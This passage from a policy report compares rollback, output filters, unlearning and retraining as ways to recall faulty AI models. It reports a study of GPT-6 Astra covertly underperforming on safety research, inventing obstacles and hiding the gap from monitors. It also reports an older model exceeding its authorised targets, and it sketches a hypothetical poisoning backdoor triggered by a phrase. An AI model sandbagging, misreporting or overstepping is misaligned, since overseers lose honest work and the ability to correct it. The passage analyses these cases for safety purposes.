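| Rollback | Needs to know which versions have the fault | Yes, in about a day if the old version is ready | Only by removing the update that brought the fault | Fairly easy, by running the same tests on both versions | No, older faults can return |
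| Output filter | Has to run wherever the model runs | Days to weeks | No | Only against the attacks that testers try | Blocks some harmless requests |
| Unlearning | New weights must replace every old copy | Probably weeks | Only if the cause is known material, and often only partly | Hard | Can damage other abilities |
| Retraining | New weights must replace every old copy | No, it can take months | Only if the developer knows what to change | Easy for missing data, hard for behaviour | No, the result is a new model |

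No tool passes every test, so a company would have to combine them. It would restrict or switch off the model within hours, move users to an older version if a suitable one exists, and then work on a repair. Passing the first test depends much more on records than on the tool, and no tool passes it for an open-weight model that strangers have downloaded.

### Known data and unknown causes

Unlearning needs a forget set, and for many dangerous behaviours nobody can write one. A person who asks for erasure can name the information to remove, such as a settlement or a home address, and GEMA could give the court the titles of nine songs. But someone who reports a dangerous behaviour can usually describe only what the model did, and the developer has to find out why.

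A company has one to three months to act on an erasure request, but it may have to begin a recall the same day.

OpenAI described a fault of this kind in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they asked for help with some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research on making AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other, and it did not disclose that it was doing worse work. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

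OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, which included teaching other models to evade monitors. The company writes that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. The gap had grown during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

Erasure tools would help very little here. Engineers could not identify which text to unlearn, and removing everything about AI safety research would make the model worse at the work they wanted it to do. An output filter would have to tell deliberate failure from ordinary failure on tasks the model usually fails, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The company could retrain the model from a checkpoint saved before the gap opened, which would avoid repeating the first and largest stage of training. But it would still have to change the reinforcement learning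 without knowing what to change.

Even to measure the fault, a tester needs about 490 independent graded items under each description. That number gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16% at the usual level of statistical significance. A researcher could not tell from one disappointing result whether the model had held back.

### When an older version is safer

Rolling back to GPT-5.6 Sol is the one option that would clearly have removed this fault, because that model barely had it. However, OpenAI also tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target, as its models had done in the attack on Hugging Face. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. A full rollback would therefore have replaced a model that sometimes holds back on safety research with one much more inclined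 to attack things it was told to leave alone. Product safeguards would presumably reduce the 48% rate, but the rollback would then depend on them.

A company can also roll back for only one purpose. For example, OpenAI could have its researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol for the affected safety work, inside a well-isolated system, and leave everyone else on GPT-6 Astra. This requires keeping both models in service, which costs money.

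Whether rolling back can remove a fault depends on when the fault began, as Waymo's recalls show. The school bus behaviour appeared only with the August release, so reverting to the previous release in late September might have stopped it several weeks before the fix arrived. Waymo's report does not mention whether the company considered this. The flood recall covers vehicles dating back to March 2022 and two generations of the software, so Waymo probably had no earlier driverless version without the fault.

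A rollback is most useful soon after an update, when the company still remembers how the old version behaved and has safeguards ready for it. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o was nearly ideal because the previous version had been in use until a few days earlier. After six months, the old version is a worse choice. Attackers may have published jailbreaks for it, and it may lack filters the company has since added for newer models. The company may also have had to delete it after an erasure request.

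### Can a developer remove dangerous knowledge?

Unlearning looks most promising when the danger comes from knowledge in the model, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious, because engineers can at least collect examples of what to remove.

Much of this research started with *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer security. The questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge and leave out the most dangerous details. The same researchers introduced RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. RMU lowered the accuracy of a small model, Zephyr-7B, on the biology questions from 64% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58% to 57%.

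This impressive result did not hold up when people attacked it. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that further training on just ten unrelated examples could bring back most of the hazardous abilities, because the knowledge had mostly stayed in the weights.

Better algorithms may not solve the whole problem. Barez and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, note that harmful capabilities can emerge from benign knowledge. A model that understands ordinary microbiology and laboratory technique could work out some of what the engineers removed. Much knowledge also has both good and bad uses. Removing what a model knows about exploiting software vulnerabilities would stop it from helping someone attack a power company, but would also stop it from helping the engineers who protect one. Barez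 and colleagues also note that it is hard to verify that a capability is gone.

Removal lasts longer if it involves more retraining. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues first unlearned the unwanted material, then partly randomised a copy of the model and trained the copy to imitate the unlearned one. The trained copy resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing. For a training run that cost $400 million, that would still cost $240–320 million. The researchers also worked with small models.

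Another approach prepares for removal during training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) directs what a model learns from hazardous text into a chosen part of its weights, which the developer can then delete. Attackers needed seven times as many training steps to restore the lost knowledge as after RMU. A developer could keep this part in a version for trusted biologists and delete it from the public one, but can't add the separation to a model already trained in the ordinary way. For such models, the 2026 tests of approximate unlearning described earlier are not encouraging.

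The best evidence is for filtering the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing required. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times as much as models protected after training could withstand. They showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the question, so a model with web search might look it up.

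Filtering can also achieve much less. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic reduced a model's accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance. The results are hard to compare because the models, filters and questions differed.

Filtering training data helps only the next model. To use it in a recall, a developer would have to retrain, and would need to switch off or restrict the dangerous version for months in the meantime. Hazardous knowledge is also only part of the problem, and filtering out hazardous documents would not have removed GPT-6 Astra's habit of holding back.

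### Where the same capacity would help

Shared tools would be most valuable in a recall caused by bad training data. Suppose a developer learns that a dataset it bought contains text planted to make models insert a security flaw into programs whenever a certain phrase appears. The developer trained versions 3 and 4 of its model on that dataset, but not version 2. Twelve businesses hold copies of version 4.

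A company that had prepared properly for erasure requests could respond well:

- Its data lineage would show within hours that versions 3 and 4 are affected and version 2 is not.
- Its list of recipients, which it needs under Article 19 of the GDPR, would tell it which 12 businesses to contact.
- If it had followed CNIL's advice, its contracts would require those businesses to move to the corrected version.
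- It could retrain without the planted text, using the same process as for a batch of erasure requests, and would already know how to test and release the result.

Without these preparations, the company might spend weeks searching old training records while the flaw spread into its customers' software, and its engineers would have to invent a redeployment procedure during an emergency. A company that replaces its model every few months in response to legal requests would have practised redeployment many times, which matters a great deal when it has only hours to act.

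This argument holds only if companies have built more than the law has so far required. Large developers mostly respond to erasure requests with exclusion lists and filters, neither of which would help in the example. An exclusion list would not remove what versions 3 and 4 have already learned from the planted text, and the company could not write a reliable filter until it knew the phrase that triggers the flaw.

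Erasure can also prevent rollback in a safety recall, because the company may have had to delete version 2, its only safe fallback. Investigators need the faulty version 4 as well, to find the cause of the fault. A company that deletes every version it no longer serves will please a privacy regulator but make a safety investigation much harder.

The main difficulty in a recall is also usually noticing the fault, establishing how serious it is and finding its cause, before anyone replaces a model. Anthropic needed a month to end its routing fault in 2025, and OpenAI needed specially matched tasks to measure the fault in GPT-6 Astra. Erasure work gives a company almost no practice at this, because the person who complains tells the company what is wrong. A developer that wants to be ready for a recall would do better to spend extra money on monitoring and testing than on unlearning.

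Few of the known incidents resemble the planted-text example. A change in how software predicted traffic caused the school bus fault, a new mix of training signals made GPT-4o sycophantic, and Fable 5's problem was in its safeguards. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the clearest case of a danger that came at least partly from identifiable training data, and people had downloaded the model millions of times before LAION released a cleaned dataset.
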